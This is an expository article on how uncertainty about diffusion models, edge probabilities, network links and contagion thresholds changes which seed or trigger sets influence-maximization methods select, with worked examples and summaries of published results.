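# How Uncertainty About the Diffusion Model Changes Critical Trigger Sets

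## Trigger sets and diffusion models

A critical trigger set is a small group of nodes in a network whose activation or failure starts a cascade that reaches a large share of the other nodes. The nodes may be customers who recommend a product to their friends, power stations whose failure overloads their neighbours, or software agents that repost one another's messages. A marketer looks for such a set to start a cascade, while an engineer looks for one to decide which nodes to protect first. Both need a model of how activation passes from node to node, but people seldom know that model well, and the search may return a different set under different assumptions.

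### Two search problems

A network consists of nodes and directed edges, where an edge from u to v means that u can influence v. Each node is either active or inactive, and in the standard models an active node stays active. A cascade starts from a set S of active nodes, called the trigger set (papers on marketing usually call it the seed set). Activation spreads along the edges step by step, and the cascade ends at the first step that adds no new active node. Because activation is partly random, the usual measure of a trigger set is its spread, σ(S), the expected number of active nodes at the end, including those in S.

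An average spread of about 100 nodes can mean that the spread reaches about 100 nodes every time, or that it reaches 1,000 nodes one time in ten and almost none otherwise. Those two networks are very different for someone worried about rare large failures.

The search for a trigger set can be posed as either of two problems. In the fixed-size problem, the task is to find the set of k nodes with the largest spread, for a given k. A firm with fifty free samples to hand out faces this problem. Domingos and Richardson raised it for marketing, and *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) recast it as a problem in discrete optimisation. In the target-spread problem, the task is to find the smallest set S whose spread σ(S) is at least a given target η. A grid operator who wants to know how few failures could black out half a region faces this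 problem. *Approximation Analysis of Influence Spread in Social Networks* (Goyal, Bonchi and colleagues, 2010) treats it at length.

Both problems are NP-hard under the standard models, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Trying every set is impractical because a network of 1,000 nodes contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

### The independent cascade model

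The independent cascade model attaches a probability p(u,v) to each edge. A cascade then runs as follows.

1. Activate the trigger set at step 0.
2. At each later step, take the nodes that became active in the step before. Each of them gets one chance to activate each of its inactive neighbours, and the attempt from u on v succeeds with probability p(u,v), whatever has happened so far.
3. Nodes that have just become active get their own chances in the following step. A failed attempt never gets a repeat.
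4. Stop when a step adds no node.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos found that this process can be treated as reachability in a random graph, and nearly all later theory relies on this view. Each attempt along an edge is a biased coin flip, and flipping all the coins before the cascade begins does not change the outcome. Each edge is kept with its own probability and called live, and the rest are deleted. The nodes active at the end are exactly those reachable from the trigger set along live edges, and the spread is the average number of such nodes over all the coin flips.

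A small network of 57 nodes illustrates the calculation. It has two separate parts, a star and a tree. In the star, a hub has edges to 10 leaves. In the tree, a root has edges to 5 middle nodes, each of which has edges to 8 leaves of its own. All edges point outwards and have the same probability p.

When the hub is the only starting node, it counts for 1 and reaches each of the 10 leaves with probability p, so its spread is 1 + 10p. The root reaches each of the 5 middle nodes with probability p and each of the 40 leaves behind them with probability p², since reaching a leaf takes two live edges in a row. The root's spread is therefore 1 + 5p + 40p². A middle node has spread 1 + 8p, and a leaf has spread 1.

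With p = 0.1, these values are 2.0 for the hub, 1.9 for the root and 1.8 for a middle node. The hub is narrowly the best single node, but only while p is below 1/8. The root's only advantage over the hub comes from nodes two steps away, which contribute the p² term. That term is small when p is small and grows quickly as p rises.

### The linear threshold model

In the independent cascade model, each contact acts separately, while the linear threshold model adds up their influence. In the latter, each edge from w to v has a weight, and the weights of all edges into v sum to at most 1.

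1. Draw a threshold for every node at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Activate the trigger set.
3. At each step, activate every inactive node whose active neighbours have weights that sum to at least its threshold.
4. Stop when a step adds no node.

Only the first step, drawing the thresholds, is random; the rest of the process is deterministic. In the journal version of their paper, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) explain that random thresholds stand in for "our lack of knowledge" of the true ones. The spread under this model is therefore already an average over the modeller's uncertainty about the thresholds, but it assumes that the thresholds are independent and that every value is equally likely.

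This model also has a live-edge picture, but with a different rule for keeping edges. Each node keeps at most one incoming edge. It keeps the edge from w with probability equal to that edge's weight, and keeps none with the remaining probability. Kempe and colleagues proved that the nodes reachable from the trigger set then have the same distribution as the nodes active at the end of the threshold process.

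In the star-and-tree example, no node has more than one incoming edge. If each edge has weight p, the two models therefore keep edges in the same way, and the formulas above hold for both. The choice between the models matters only where a node has more than one contact that could activate it.

### Complex contagion

*Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) distinguishes simple contagions, for which one active source can be enough, from complex contagions, for which a node needs contact with several. One of its examples is the fax machine, which is worth nothing to its only owner and gains value with each further owner. Another is a new medical technology that physicians, even after its formal approval, would not adopt until they had seen several colleagues use it. In the simplest version, every node needs two active contacts, so a trigger set of one node cannot activate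 any others, as *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) illustrates.

Repeated exposure can make adoption more likely without reinforcement, which requires later contacts to be more persuasive than earlier ones. Under the independent cascade model with p = 0.5, a node with two active contacts activates with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, even though each contact has only a 0.5 chance of activating it. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) uses this distinction to define simple and complex contagion. Each exposure to a new active contact leads to adoption with probability p₁ as long as the node has met fewer than i different active contacts, and with probability p₂ from the i-th contact on. The contagion is simple if p₁ = p₂ and complex, with positive reinforcement, if p₁ < p₂. The strict threshold rule, under which a node never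 adopts below the threshold and always adopts once it reaches it, is the extreme case p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1.

Under a looser reading of that definition, any rise in the chance of activation per exposure would count as reinforcement, so the linear threshold model would have some too. Suppose a node has four contacts, each with weight 1/4. The first activates it with probability 1/4. If all earlier contacts fail, the second succeeds with probability 1/3, the third with probability 1/2, and the fourth with certainty. However, each contact adds the same 1/4 to the total probability that the node activates, and the theory of greedy selection depends on these totals.

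### Why greedy selection works

Since an exact search is infeasible, most algorithms for trigger sets are greedy. They start from the empty set, add the node that raises the spread most, and repeat until the set has k nodes. This method has a guarantee when the spread has two properties.

The spread is monotone if adding nodes never lowers it: σ(S) ≤ σ(T) whenever S is contained in T. It is submodular if a node adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

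σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T), whenever S ⊆ T and v is not in T.

In the star-and-tree example, a middle node adds 1 + 8p on its own, but only (1 − p)(1 + 8p) to a set that already holds the root, because the root would have activated it anyway with probability p.

The live-edge picture shows why both properties hold under the independent cascade model. Once the outcomes of all the coin flips are fixed, each node can reach a definite set of nodes, and a trigger set reaches the union of its members' sets. A new node v adds the nodes it can reach that are not already in the union. A larger trigger set already covers more, so v adds less. This is true for every outcome of the coin flips, so it is also true on average. The same argument works for the linear threshold model, with its own rule for live edges.

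A set of k nodes chosen by the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible spread. To see why, let OPT be the best spread that any k nodes can achieve, and let S be the set built so far, with spread σ(S). Adding all k nodes of the best set to S would bring the spread to at least OPT, closing the gap OPT − σ(S). By submodularity, the gains from adding each of these nodes to S separately sum to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it alone. The greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ OPT, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of OPT. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this theorem for submodular functions in general, and Kempe and colleagues applied it to cascades.

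Greedy selection can miss the best set even in a tiny network. With p = 0.1 and k = 3, it picks the hub, then the root, then a middle node, for a spread of 5.52. The best set, the hub with two middle nodes, has a spread of 5.6. The greedy set reaches 98.6% of that optimum, far above the guaranteed 63% (1 − 1/e). Kempe and colleagues show that guaranteeing a factor better than 1 − 1/e for independent cascades is NP-hard.

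Computing σ(S) exactly is also intractable, so programs estimate it by simulating the cascade many times and taking the mean, which lowers the guarantee by an arbitrarily small ε. In their 2003 experiments on a co-authorship network of 10,748 physicists, Kempe and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each candidate set. Under the linear threshold model, the greedy sets outperformed sets of the best-connected nodes by about 18%. Most of the progress since then has been in speed. Spaeh, Haris and colleagues (2026) still aim for a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε with the algorithms they propose in *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades*.

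For the target-spread problem, the greedy method adds nodes until the spread comes within a chosen shortfall ε of the target η. Goyal and colleagues prove that the resulting set is at most 1 + ln(η/ε) times as large as the smallest set that reaches η in full. With a target of 100 nodes and a shortfall of 1, the factor is 5.6. This bound is too loose to help the grid operator much, because when a greedy search returns 28 nodes, 5 might still be enough.

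These guarantees can fail under complex contagion. Suppose v activates only when both a and b are active, and a and b have no other neighbours. Adding b to the empty set activates one node, b itself, but adding b to {a} activates two, b and v. Because the gain from b grows with the set, a method that evaluates nodes one at a time misses the value of choosing a and b together. When every node has a fixed, known threshold, Kempe and colleagues prove that in general it is NP-hard to come within a factor n^(1−ε) of the best spread in a network of n nodes, for any ε > 0, which is close to no guarantee. Mossel and Roch later identified a tractable case, showing that with random thresholds the whole spread is submodular as long as each node's activation probability is a monotone, submodular function of its set of active neighbours.

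### What may be unknown

Every guarantee above compares the greedy set with the best set under the model given to the algorithm. If that model is wrong, the 63% guarantee may not hold for the actual diffusion process. Three parts of the model can be wrong.

The parameters are the edge probabilities, weights and thresholds. He and Kempe (2015) point out in *Stability of Influence Maximization* that nobody can observe the strength of influence between two people directly. Researchers have to infer it from behaviour or from what people report, and it changes with the product or idea that is spreading.

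The links in a social network may be uncertain too. He and Kempe suggest that "social link" has no proper definition, so any map of the network is an approximation. In their survey *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence*, De Nittis and Gatti (2018) treat an unknown network as a problem separate from the choice of diffusion model.

The propagation rule is the last of the three sources of uncertainty, and the hardest to quantify. An error in a probability has a measurable size, but independent cascades, linear thresholds and complex contagion differ in kind. The choice of rule also determines whether the greedy algorithm's approximation guarantee applies.

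Networks of AI agents combine uncertainty about the links, the parameters and the diffusion rule. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents on Moltbook, a social platform where every participant is an agent driven by a language model. Their links form through replies, mentions and votes while the platform runs, so the network can't be fully mapped in advance. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) describes the systematic study of such networks as still limited. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that an agent's probability of sharing a post varied with the post and the agent's number of contacts, and fitted neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed count of active contacts. By contrast, *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*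 (2026) reports that adoption in Moltbook logs rises with exposure at a diminishing rate, which looks more like simple contagion. These results need not conflict, since the first comes from prompting a single small model under controlled conditions and the second from a live platform, but neither establishes which rule would apply to another population of agents.

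## Errors in edge probabilities and links

An error in the edge probabilities or the map of links can change which nodes a search returns, lead it to choose a set with less spread than the best one, or make the predicted spread wrong. These effects often occur separately, so measuring only one gives little information about the others.

### Changed nodes, lost spread and wrong forecasts

In the star-and-tree example, the best single node switches from the hub to the root at p = 0.125, where their spreads, 1 + 10p and 1 + 5p + 40p², are equal. In each row of the table, someone assumes a value of p and picks the best node for it, but the true value is different.

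| Assumed p | True p | Chosen node | Best node | Predicted spread | Actual spread | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.13 | hub | root | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | root | root | 3.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 in the star, 0.3 in the tree | hub | root | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | hub | root | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

In the first row, an error of 0.01 changes the choice, but the hub's actual spread is only 1% below the root's. An error that barely crosses the switching point loses little spread here because the two candidates have equal spread at that point. The error in the second row is far larger and makes the forecast 62% too low, but no spread is lost. In the third row, the forecast for the hub is exactly right, but the root would have reached three times as many nodes. In the last row, the choice changes, spread is lost, and the forecast is wrong. An exact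 search loses spread only if the error changes which nodes it selects.

On real networks, the chosen nodes can vary a great deal with almost no effect on the size of the outbreak. Erkol, Faqeeh and Radicchi (2018), in *Influence maximization in noisy networks*, ran a greedy search for 100 nodes many times on an email network of 1,133 people, using the correct links and the correct probability. The results varied because the search estimates spread from random simulations. Two runs shared, on average, about three-quarters of their nodes at half the critical probability and about 62% at twice the critical probability. The size of the outbreak varied by about 1% or less. A low overlap between two sets is therefore weak evidence that one of them is worse.

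### Small errors near the percolation threshold

He and Kempe constructed a case in which small errors in edge probabilities lead to a choice that achieves almost none of the possible spread. The network consists of two separate cliques of n nodes each, and every node in a clique has an edge to every other node in it. The estimated probability of every edge is 1/n, and the task is to choose one node.

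In a large clique of n nodes with edge probability p, a newly active node activates about m = np others while most of the clique is still inactive. If m is below 1, successive steps add about m, m², m³, ... nodes, and the average cascade stops at about 1/(1 − m) nodes, however large the clique is. If m is above 1, the cascade has a fixed chance of reaching a fixed share of the clique. The clique's percolation threshold is p = 1/n, where m = 1. Above this threshold, live edges join a large share of the nodes into one component.

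Suppose the true probabilities are 20% below the estimate in one clique and 20% above it in the other. All nodes look identical under the estimates, so an algorithm cannot tell which clique is weaker. Any node it picks may be in the weak clique, where the cascade stays small, while a node in the strong clique would have reached a number of nodes proportional to n. In that case, the algorithm's share of the attainable spread falls towards zero as n grows, even though the relative error stays at 20%.

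He and Kempe checked the effect by simulation on a clique of 200 nodes, starting from a single node.

| Error in every edge | Spread if all probabilities are too high by this much in the estimate | Spread if all are too low by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | 15.1 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66.5 |

For the low values, the formula 1/(1 − m) gives 5 at an error of 20% and 2 at 50%, close to the simulated 4.3 and 2.0. With two such cliques and an error of 20%, the wrong choice would reach less than a fifth of the attainable spread.

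He and Kempe point out that the argument also works for well-connected networks in which every node has the same small number of edges, because these have a sharp percolation threshold too. The fragility therefore does not come from the large number of edges per node. Away from the threshold, spread changes much more smoothly with p. Mathematicians have located the threshold for only a few families of networks, so He and Kempe doubt that anyone will find a simple description of which networks are fragile.

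### Searching for the largest possible error

Without such a description, an algorithm might still diagnose fragility case by case. He and Kempe give each edge an interval that contains its true probability. Raising an edge's probability never lowers the spread of any set. For a fixed trigger set S, the highest possible spread σ⁺(S) therefore occurs when every edge is at the top of its interval, and the lowest, σ⁻(S), when every edge is at the bottom. Influence difference maximization is the problem of finding the set of k nodes with the largest gap

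δ(S) = σ⁺(S) − σ⁻(S).

If D is the largest gap between the predicted and true spread of any set of k nodes, an exact search picks a set whose true spread is at most 2D below the best possible. This is because the model can overestimate the chosen set by at most D and underestimate the best set by at most D. A large D does not necessarily lead to a wrong choice. In the second row of the first table, for example, the predicted spread is off by 5.8 nodes and the choice is still right.

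No efficient algorithm can approximate the largest gap well in general. The proof translates into this problem another hard one, finding a graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of nodes with no link between any two.

1. Give each node i of the graph a left copy and a right copy.
2. If i and j are neighbours in the graph, draw an edge from the left copy of i to the right copy of j, and another from the left copy of j to the right copy of i. These edges have probability 1.
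3. Draw an edge from the left copy of each node to its own right copy, with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

If a trigger set contains only left copies, the right copy of i adds to the gap only when the set reaches it through its uncertain edge and through no certain edge. This requires the set to contain the left copy of i but not of any of i's neighbours. The nodes that add to the gap therefore form an independent set, and the largest gap equals the size of the largest independent set. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that size within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP without error in expected polynomial time.

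This result replaces a false claim in the 2014 conference version, where He and Kempe stated that the gap was submodular, which would have allowed an approximation algorithm with a guarantee. Debmalya Mandal, Jean Pouget-Abadie and Yaron Singer found a counterexample with four nodes in a chain, u → v → x → y, in which only the first edge is uncertain. The gap is 3 with the trigger set {u}, because v, x and y all depend on that edge, and 1 with {u, x}. Adding v removes the uncertainty, which lowers the gap by 3 for the smaller set and by 1 for the larger. Submodularity requires the larger set to gain no more from v than the smaller one does, but −1 is more than −3. The corrected version of 2015 withdraws the claim and adds the hardness proof.

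He and Kempe also reran their experiments for the corrected version. They used four kinds of artificial network with 400 nodes each (grids, random regular graphs, small-world networks and preferential-attachment networks, which have a few very well-connected nodes). They also used a co-authorship network of 1,768 computer scientists and a network of 274 Twitter users who posted about the Haiti earthquake. The basic edge probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 and the error from 1% to 50%. They searched for the largest gap with a randomised greedy algorithm. The gaps it found were fairly small at errors of 10% or less, but from about 20% He and Kempe judged them large enough to swamp the spread being maximised. The gap also tended to grow with the basic probability.

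The algorithm has no guarantee of finding the largest gap, so finding only small gaps does not show that a network is safe. The large gaps it finds are real, but they compare all probabilities at their highest with all at their lowest. They show that forecasts are unreliable, but not how much spread the chosen set would lose.

One result seems to conflict with the clique argument. On random regular graphs, where every node has d links, the percolation threshold is about 1/d. He and Kempe set the edge probability 20% below the threshold, at it, and 20% above it, and divided the largest gap they found by the greatest spread. They report that this ratio was smallest at the threshold. They write that this agrees with *Sensitivity of Diffusion Dynamics to Network Uncertainty* (Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014), but Adiga and colleagues found the opposite, that diffusion is stable except near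 the critical probability.

A rough calculation also suggests a maximum at the threshold. If 400 nodes mix evenly and 20 of them start active, the final active share x satisfies 1 − x = 0.95e^(−mx), where m is again the average number of nodes that one active node activates early on. With an error of 20%, the ratio is 0.81 for m = 0.8, 0.93 for m = 1 and 0.77 for m = 1.2. "Minimum" is therefore probably a mistake for "maximum". The calculation also shows that the peak is modest compared with the clique figures because, when 5% of the nodes start active, the cascade no longer depends on whether a single node's cascade takes off, and the transition at the threshold becomes gradual.

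### Independent and shared errors

In the clique argument, all the errors within a clique are in the same direction. Independent errors do far less harm, as He and Kempe explain. Suppose the true probability of each edge is a random number p′, drawn independently of all the other edges from a known distribution. A node's attempt to activate its neighbour is then equivalent to drawing p′ and flipping a coin with that bias, which succeeds with probability E[p′], the average of p′. The edges remain independent, so this is an ordinary independent cascade model with E[p′] in place of p. If the errors average zero, every trigger set has the same expected spread as before, and the best set is unchanged.

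Replacing each edge's probability with its average can give the wrong spread when edges share an error. In the star-and-tree example, let each edge have probability 0.02 or 0.18 with equal chance, so that the average is 0.1. With independent draws, the hub's spread is 2.0 and the root's is 1.9, just as if p were 0.1 everywhere. If a single draw sets the probability for all edges, the hub's average spread is still 2.0, but the root's is 1.12 half the time and 3.20 the other half, which averages 2.16. The root is then the better choice. Its average rises because its spread includes a p² term, and the average of p² exceeds the square of the average p whenever p varies.

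The absorption argument averages over the errors as well as the coin flips. A firm that estimates its probabilities once has only one draw of errors, so it may well pick a different set from the one it would pick with perfect data. Even so, independent errors tend to cancel within one draw. If each of 100 equal edges is off by a random amount between −20% and +20%, their sum is typically off by about 1.2%. But a 20% bias shared by all the edges shifts the sum by 20%, however many edges there are.

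An experiment by Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan (2011), in *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization*, fits this account. They learned edge probabilities among about 13,000 users of the film-rating site Flixster and 14,800 users of the photo site Flickr, using records of who rated a film or joined a group after a friend did. They then changed each learned probability by a random amount of up to 20% and chose 50 nodes again. On both sites, 44 of the 50 nodes stayed the same.

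They also chose sets under three common assumptions that ignore the records:

- every edge has probability 0.01;
- each edge has 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 at random;
- each edge into a node has probability 1 divided by the number of such edges.

On Flixster these sets shared between 3 and 6 nodes with the set from the learned probabilities, and on Flickr they shared none. The sets from the first two assumptions had 44 nodes in common on Flickr, so agreement between assumptions was little evidence that either was accurate. Goyal and colleagues compared the forecasts with real cascades held back from the learning step. The learned probabilities gave by far the most accurate forecasts overall, although a uniform probability of 0.01 did well for small cascades on Flixster.

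However, stability under random noise does not show that the learned probabilities are right. The first node chosen on Flixster was user 168766, who had rated a single film. Twenty neighbours rated it afterwards, so the learning method gave the edges to all twenty a probability of 1. The predicted spread was 499.6, compared with 1.08 under another model that Goyal and colleagues built directly from the records and that predicted real cascades better. Most of the other chosen nodes were similar, with an average of 30 recorded actions compared with 167 for all users. A greedy search selects the nodes with the largest estimates, so it tends to pick those whose influence is most overestimated. Random changes of up to 20% around these inflated values could not have revealed the error.

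Errors in social data are often correlated between edges. Some groups may underreport how often they take advice, or leave fewer visible traces of it, so the estimates for every edge into such a group are wrong in the same direction. He and Kempe (2016), in *Robust Influence Maximization*, conclude that a useful model of noise must at least allow for these correlations. But an analyst would have to learn them from the same poor data, so He and Kempe prefer to guard against the worst case.

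A recent stress test does apply a shared change, but its results are less reassuring than they look. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees*, choose nodes to maximise welfare, the sum of individual benefits that depend on whether a person is active and how many of their contacts are. On a network from the book site GoodReads, they multiplied all edge probabilities by up to 1.2, and their set stayed within 0.7% of the welfare of a reference set chosen with the true benefit functions. But the method appears to use the raised probabilities both to choose the set and to evaluate it. If so, the test measures the quality of a mathematical approximation that works best at low probabilities, not the effect of a wrong belief about p. The choice of set also made little difference on this network. In the main comparison, with 15 nodes, random sets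 came within 2.5% of the best method's welfare on GoodReads, but achieved under 7% of it on the social network Pokec.

### Missing and false links

A missing link is an edge whose assumed probability is 0 when the true one is p, and a false link is the reverse. The absorption argument therefore applies to link errors too. If each recorded link is false with probability q, and each unrecorded pair has a link with probability r, all independently, the right model gives recorded links probability p(1 − q) and all other pairs pr. An analyst who assumes the map is correct uses p and 0 instead, which are the wrong averages for every edge, so the errors do not average out to zero.

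Errors in the links and in the spreading probability can also offset each other. Erkol and colleagues randomly deleted or added links in 14 real networks, chose nodes using the altered network and a possibly wrong spreading probability, and measured the outbreak on the true network. If the analyst misses half the links but assumes twice the true probability, the average probability over the real links is about right, and the chosen set does well. Correcting only one error could make the set worse.

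The worst results came when the assumed probability was below the critical value and the true one was above it. Well-connected nodes make the best trigger set below the critical value. Above it, one large component of live edges contains most of these nodes, so starting from several of them reaches little more of the network than starting from one, and adding peripheral nodes helps more. Missing links make the mistake worse because neighbouring hubs look unconnected and the search selects them together. In this regime, Erkol and colleagues got the best results by deleting every link from the map, which amounts to choosing nodes at random.

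The figures for the email network, where the spreading probability is known exactly, show how much knowing the network's links helps in each regime. Each score is the share of the network reached, apparently averaged over chosen sets of one to 100 nodes.

| True probability relative to the critical value | Complete map | Half the links missing | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.065 |
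| Equal | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.140 |
| Double | 0.450 | 0.422 | 0.427 |

Below the critical value, nodes chosen using half the network map do almost as well as nodes chosen using the full map, while random nodes do about 30% worse. At double the critical value, random nodes do about as well as nodes chosen using half the map, and only 5% worse than nodes chosen using the full map.

Adiga and colleagues analysed how false links affect an independent cascade that starts at one random node. They add a link between each unconnected pair of the n nodes with probability ε/n, which gives each node about ε extra links. Their theorem covers transmission probabilities p so small that a node activates far fewer than one neighbour on average. The live edges of the original network then leave nearly every node isolated, so the size of the cascade depends on the added links. About εp of these are live at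 each node, and a large component forms once εp exceeds 1. For p = 0.01, the network can therefore gain up to about 100 false links per node before a large component forms. This tolerance shrinks as p rises. In simulations on real networks, sensitivity often peaked near the predicted value of ε.

For the linear threshold model with equal weights, spread has a proven upper bound that grows only gradually with ε, and the simulations are consistent with this. In both models, the cascade's course over time, such as the date and height of its peak, was more sensitive than the final total. Because the starting nodes are random, these results concern forecasts and do not show whether the best trigger set would change.

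Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024), in *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about missing links. Both papers compare a network with the same network plus some random links, but Chandrasekhar and colleagues study a cascade that keeps growing and count active nodes at an intermediate date. If people mostly meet others nearby, the active region expands like a disc around its starting point. An unrecorded link that leads outside the disc starts a second disc among unexposed people, and further links start more. As the network grows, the ratio of the true count to the forecast can grow without limit, even when the missed links are a vanishing share of all links and too few to form a large component by themselves.

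When Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated cascades on artificial networks, the forecasts were 22% to 83% too low. In a travel network of the south-western United States, raising the minimum number of travellers for a link between two census areas from five to six led to a 56% underestimate. These figures are for a cascade in progress. The researchers note that the cascade eventually saturates the network, so the error in the final spread σ(S) could be much smaller.

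Errors about which nodes start a cascade mainly affect where it goes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues moved one starting node to a neighbouring position in data from a marketing campaign in rural India. The original and altered cascades shared only 61% of their combined activations. Two trigger sets can therefore have nearly the same spread but reach quite different people, which matters to an engineer deciding what to protect.

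Better data on the average strength of transmission would not fix such forecasts. Chandrasekhar and colleagues show that the missing links are such a small share of the total that an analyst can correctly estimate the basic reproductive number (the average number of other nodes that one active node activates early on) without them. Because the share is so small, measuring how many links are missing would also take an unrealistically large sample.

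## Errors in the propagation rule and thresholds

An analyst with the wrong edge probabilities misjudges how much each node adds to a cascade, and one with the wrong propagation rule may also misjudge how the nodes' effects combine. Under the independent cascade model, two trigger nodes that can reach the same people are partly redundant, so a good set usually keeps them apart. If people need two active contacts before they act, two trigger nodes may activate no one when they are far apart but many people when they share contacts.

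### Two hubs and a strip

An example network has 52 nodes in three separate parts. Two parts each consist of a hub with edges to 10 leaves. The third is a strip of 30 nodes in which each node points to the next two, so node 1 points to nodes 2 and 3, and so on. The task is to choose two trigger nodes.

Under the independent cascade model with p = 0.2, each hub has a spread of 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, so the two hubs together reach 6 nodes on average. Strip nodes 1 and 2 together reach only about 2.9 on average, because they activate node 3 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the cascade usually dies out within a few steps.

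Now suppose a node activates only when two of its in-neighbours are active. Each leaf has a single in-neighbour, so the hubs activate no leaves and their spread is 2. On the strip, nodes 1 and 2 activate node 3, nodes 2 and 3 activate node 4, and the cascade continues to the end of the strip.

| Rule | Two hubs | One hub and strip node 1 | Strip nodes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade, p = 0.2 | 6 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
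| One active in-neighbour is enough | 22 | 41 | 30 |
| A node needs two | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| A node needs three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A search that assumes independent cascades selects the hubs. If nodes actually need two active contacts, the hubs reach only 2 nodes, while the strip pair would reach 30. The opposite mistake does less harm here, because the strip pair still reaches about half of the 6 nodes attainable under independent cascades.

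An analyst who keeps the independent cascade model will never choose the strip pair, however accurately they estimate p. This is because, once strip node 1 is in the set, a hub adds more than strip node 2 does for every p above 0. At p = 0.5, for example, the hub adds 6 and node 2 adds about 2.

Real behaviour often doesn't fit the strict two-contact rule. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) points out that even studies presented as evidence for complex contagion find a substantial chance of adoption after contact with one adopter. Observational data are also hard to interpret because friends tend to resemble each other and may adopt the same thing independently. Some of the strongest evidence is indirect and comes from comparing how fast a behaviour spreads on clustered networks and random ones.

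The definition by Wan and colleagues covers the cases in between. Suppose the first active contact persuades a node with probability 0.2 and, if it fails, the second does so with probability p₂. At p₂ = 0.2 this is the independent cascade model, and at p₂ = 1 the strip pair reaches all 30 nodes. The strip pair overtakes the hubs at about p₂ = 0.72, so in this network reinforcement changes the best set only if the second contact is more than three times as persuasive as the first.

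### Dispersed hubs and clustered groups

The advantage of clustering also holds for a broad class of random networks. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, study networks that consist of communities, with denser links inside each community than between them. A node activates once r of its neighbours are active. The planner decides how many trigger nodes each community gets, but not which members. For r of 2 or more, in large networks that are not extremely sparse, they prove that the best plan puts every trigger node in a single community. It should be the one with the highest value of

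w · n^(1/r),

where n is the number of members and w is the probability of a link between any two of them.

The proof depends on a property opposite to submodularity. Suppose k trigger nodes in a community have failed to activate all of it. The chance that one more trigger node will activate the rest increases with k, so each node makes the next one more valuable. Moving a trigger node to another community loses this benefit.

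The best community for the trigger nodes can change with the threshold r. Suppose one community has 1,000 people and w = 0.1, and another has 10,000 people and w = 0.04. For r = 2, the formula gives 3.2 for the small community and 4.0 for the large one, so the large community is the better choice. For r = 3, it gives 1.0 and 0.86, which favors the small, dense community. An analyst who misjudges r by one contact would therefore place all the trigger nodes in the wrong community.

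A higher threshold can also stop the cascade. A fixed, small number of trigger nodes can take over a large random community only if w is at least of the order of n^(−1/r). Below that density, the final number of active nodes is almost always at most twice the number of triggers. In a community of 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the critical density corresponds to about 100 links per person for r = 2 and 460 for r = 3. There may be no single value of r, since Baumann and Starnini found that language-model agents' sharing behaviour changed with the post.

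Reinforcement can also depend on the groups people belong to. *Influential groups for seeding and sustaining nonlinear contagion in heterogeneous hypergraphs* (St-Onge, Iacopini and colleagues, 2021) models contagion in groups such as school classes. If i members of a group are active, each of the others activates at a rate of λi^ν. The exposures add up when ν = 1, and active members reinforce one another when ν is larger.

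Two trigger nodes in separate groups of ten expose 18 other nodes at a rate of λ each, while two in the same group expose 8 at a rate of 2^ν λ each. The contagion therefore starts faster from the shared group when 2^ν exceeds 18/8, or ν exceeds about 1.17. Hubs belong to more groups than other nodes, which raises the value of ν above which clustering is better. St-Onge and colleagues find the same reversal in large random networks of groups, where choosing groups works better than choosing individual nodes once the contagion is nonlinear enough. However, active nodes in their model can become inactive again, so the result does not directly concern the final spread σ(S).

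In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, Guilbeault and Centola (2021) tested the effect of thresholds by simulating cascades on 74 friendship networks of American adolescents. They gave every student the same threshold T, from 2 to 6 active friends. For each network and threshold, they picked a focal student and started the cascade by activating that student and T − 1 of the student's friends, chosen at random. They compared six ways of picking the focal student. Five used standard measures of a node's importance, such as its number of links. These measures treat a single link as enough to carry a cascade. The sixth used a new measure, complex centrality, which counts a step from one neighbourhood to the next only if at least T people connect the two.

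At T = 1, the choice of starting students made no difference, because every starting point reached everyone. Above T = 6, almost nothing spread from any of them. In between, the students with the highest complex centrality produced more adopters than those picked by any standard measure. Their advantage over the students with the most friends was 0.41 to 0.51 (a 95% confidence interval), apparently on a scale where the worst of the six strategies scores 0 and the best scores 1. That scale doesn't show how many more adopters the best strategy produced, since it can score 1 with only a small lead.

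All six strategies in the experiment used a clustered trigger set and differed only in its location, so the experiment did not compare clustered sets with dispersed ones. The new measure takes the threshold T as an input, so it is most useful to an analyst who already knows T.

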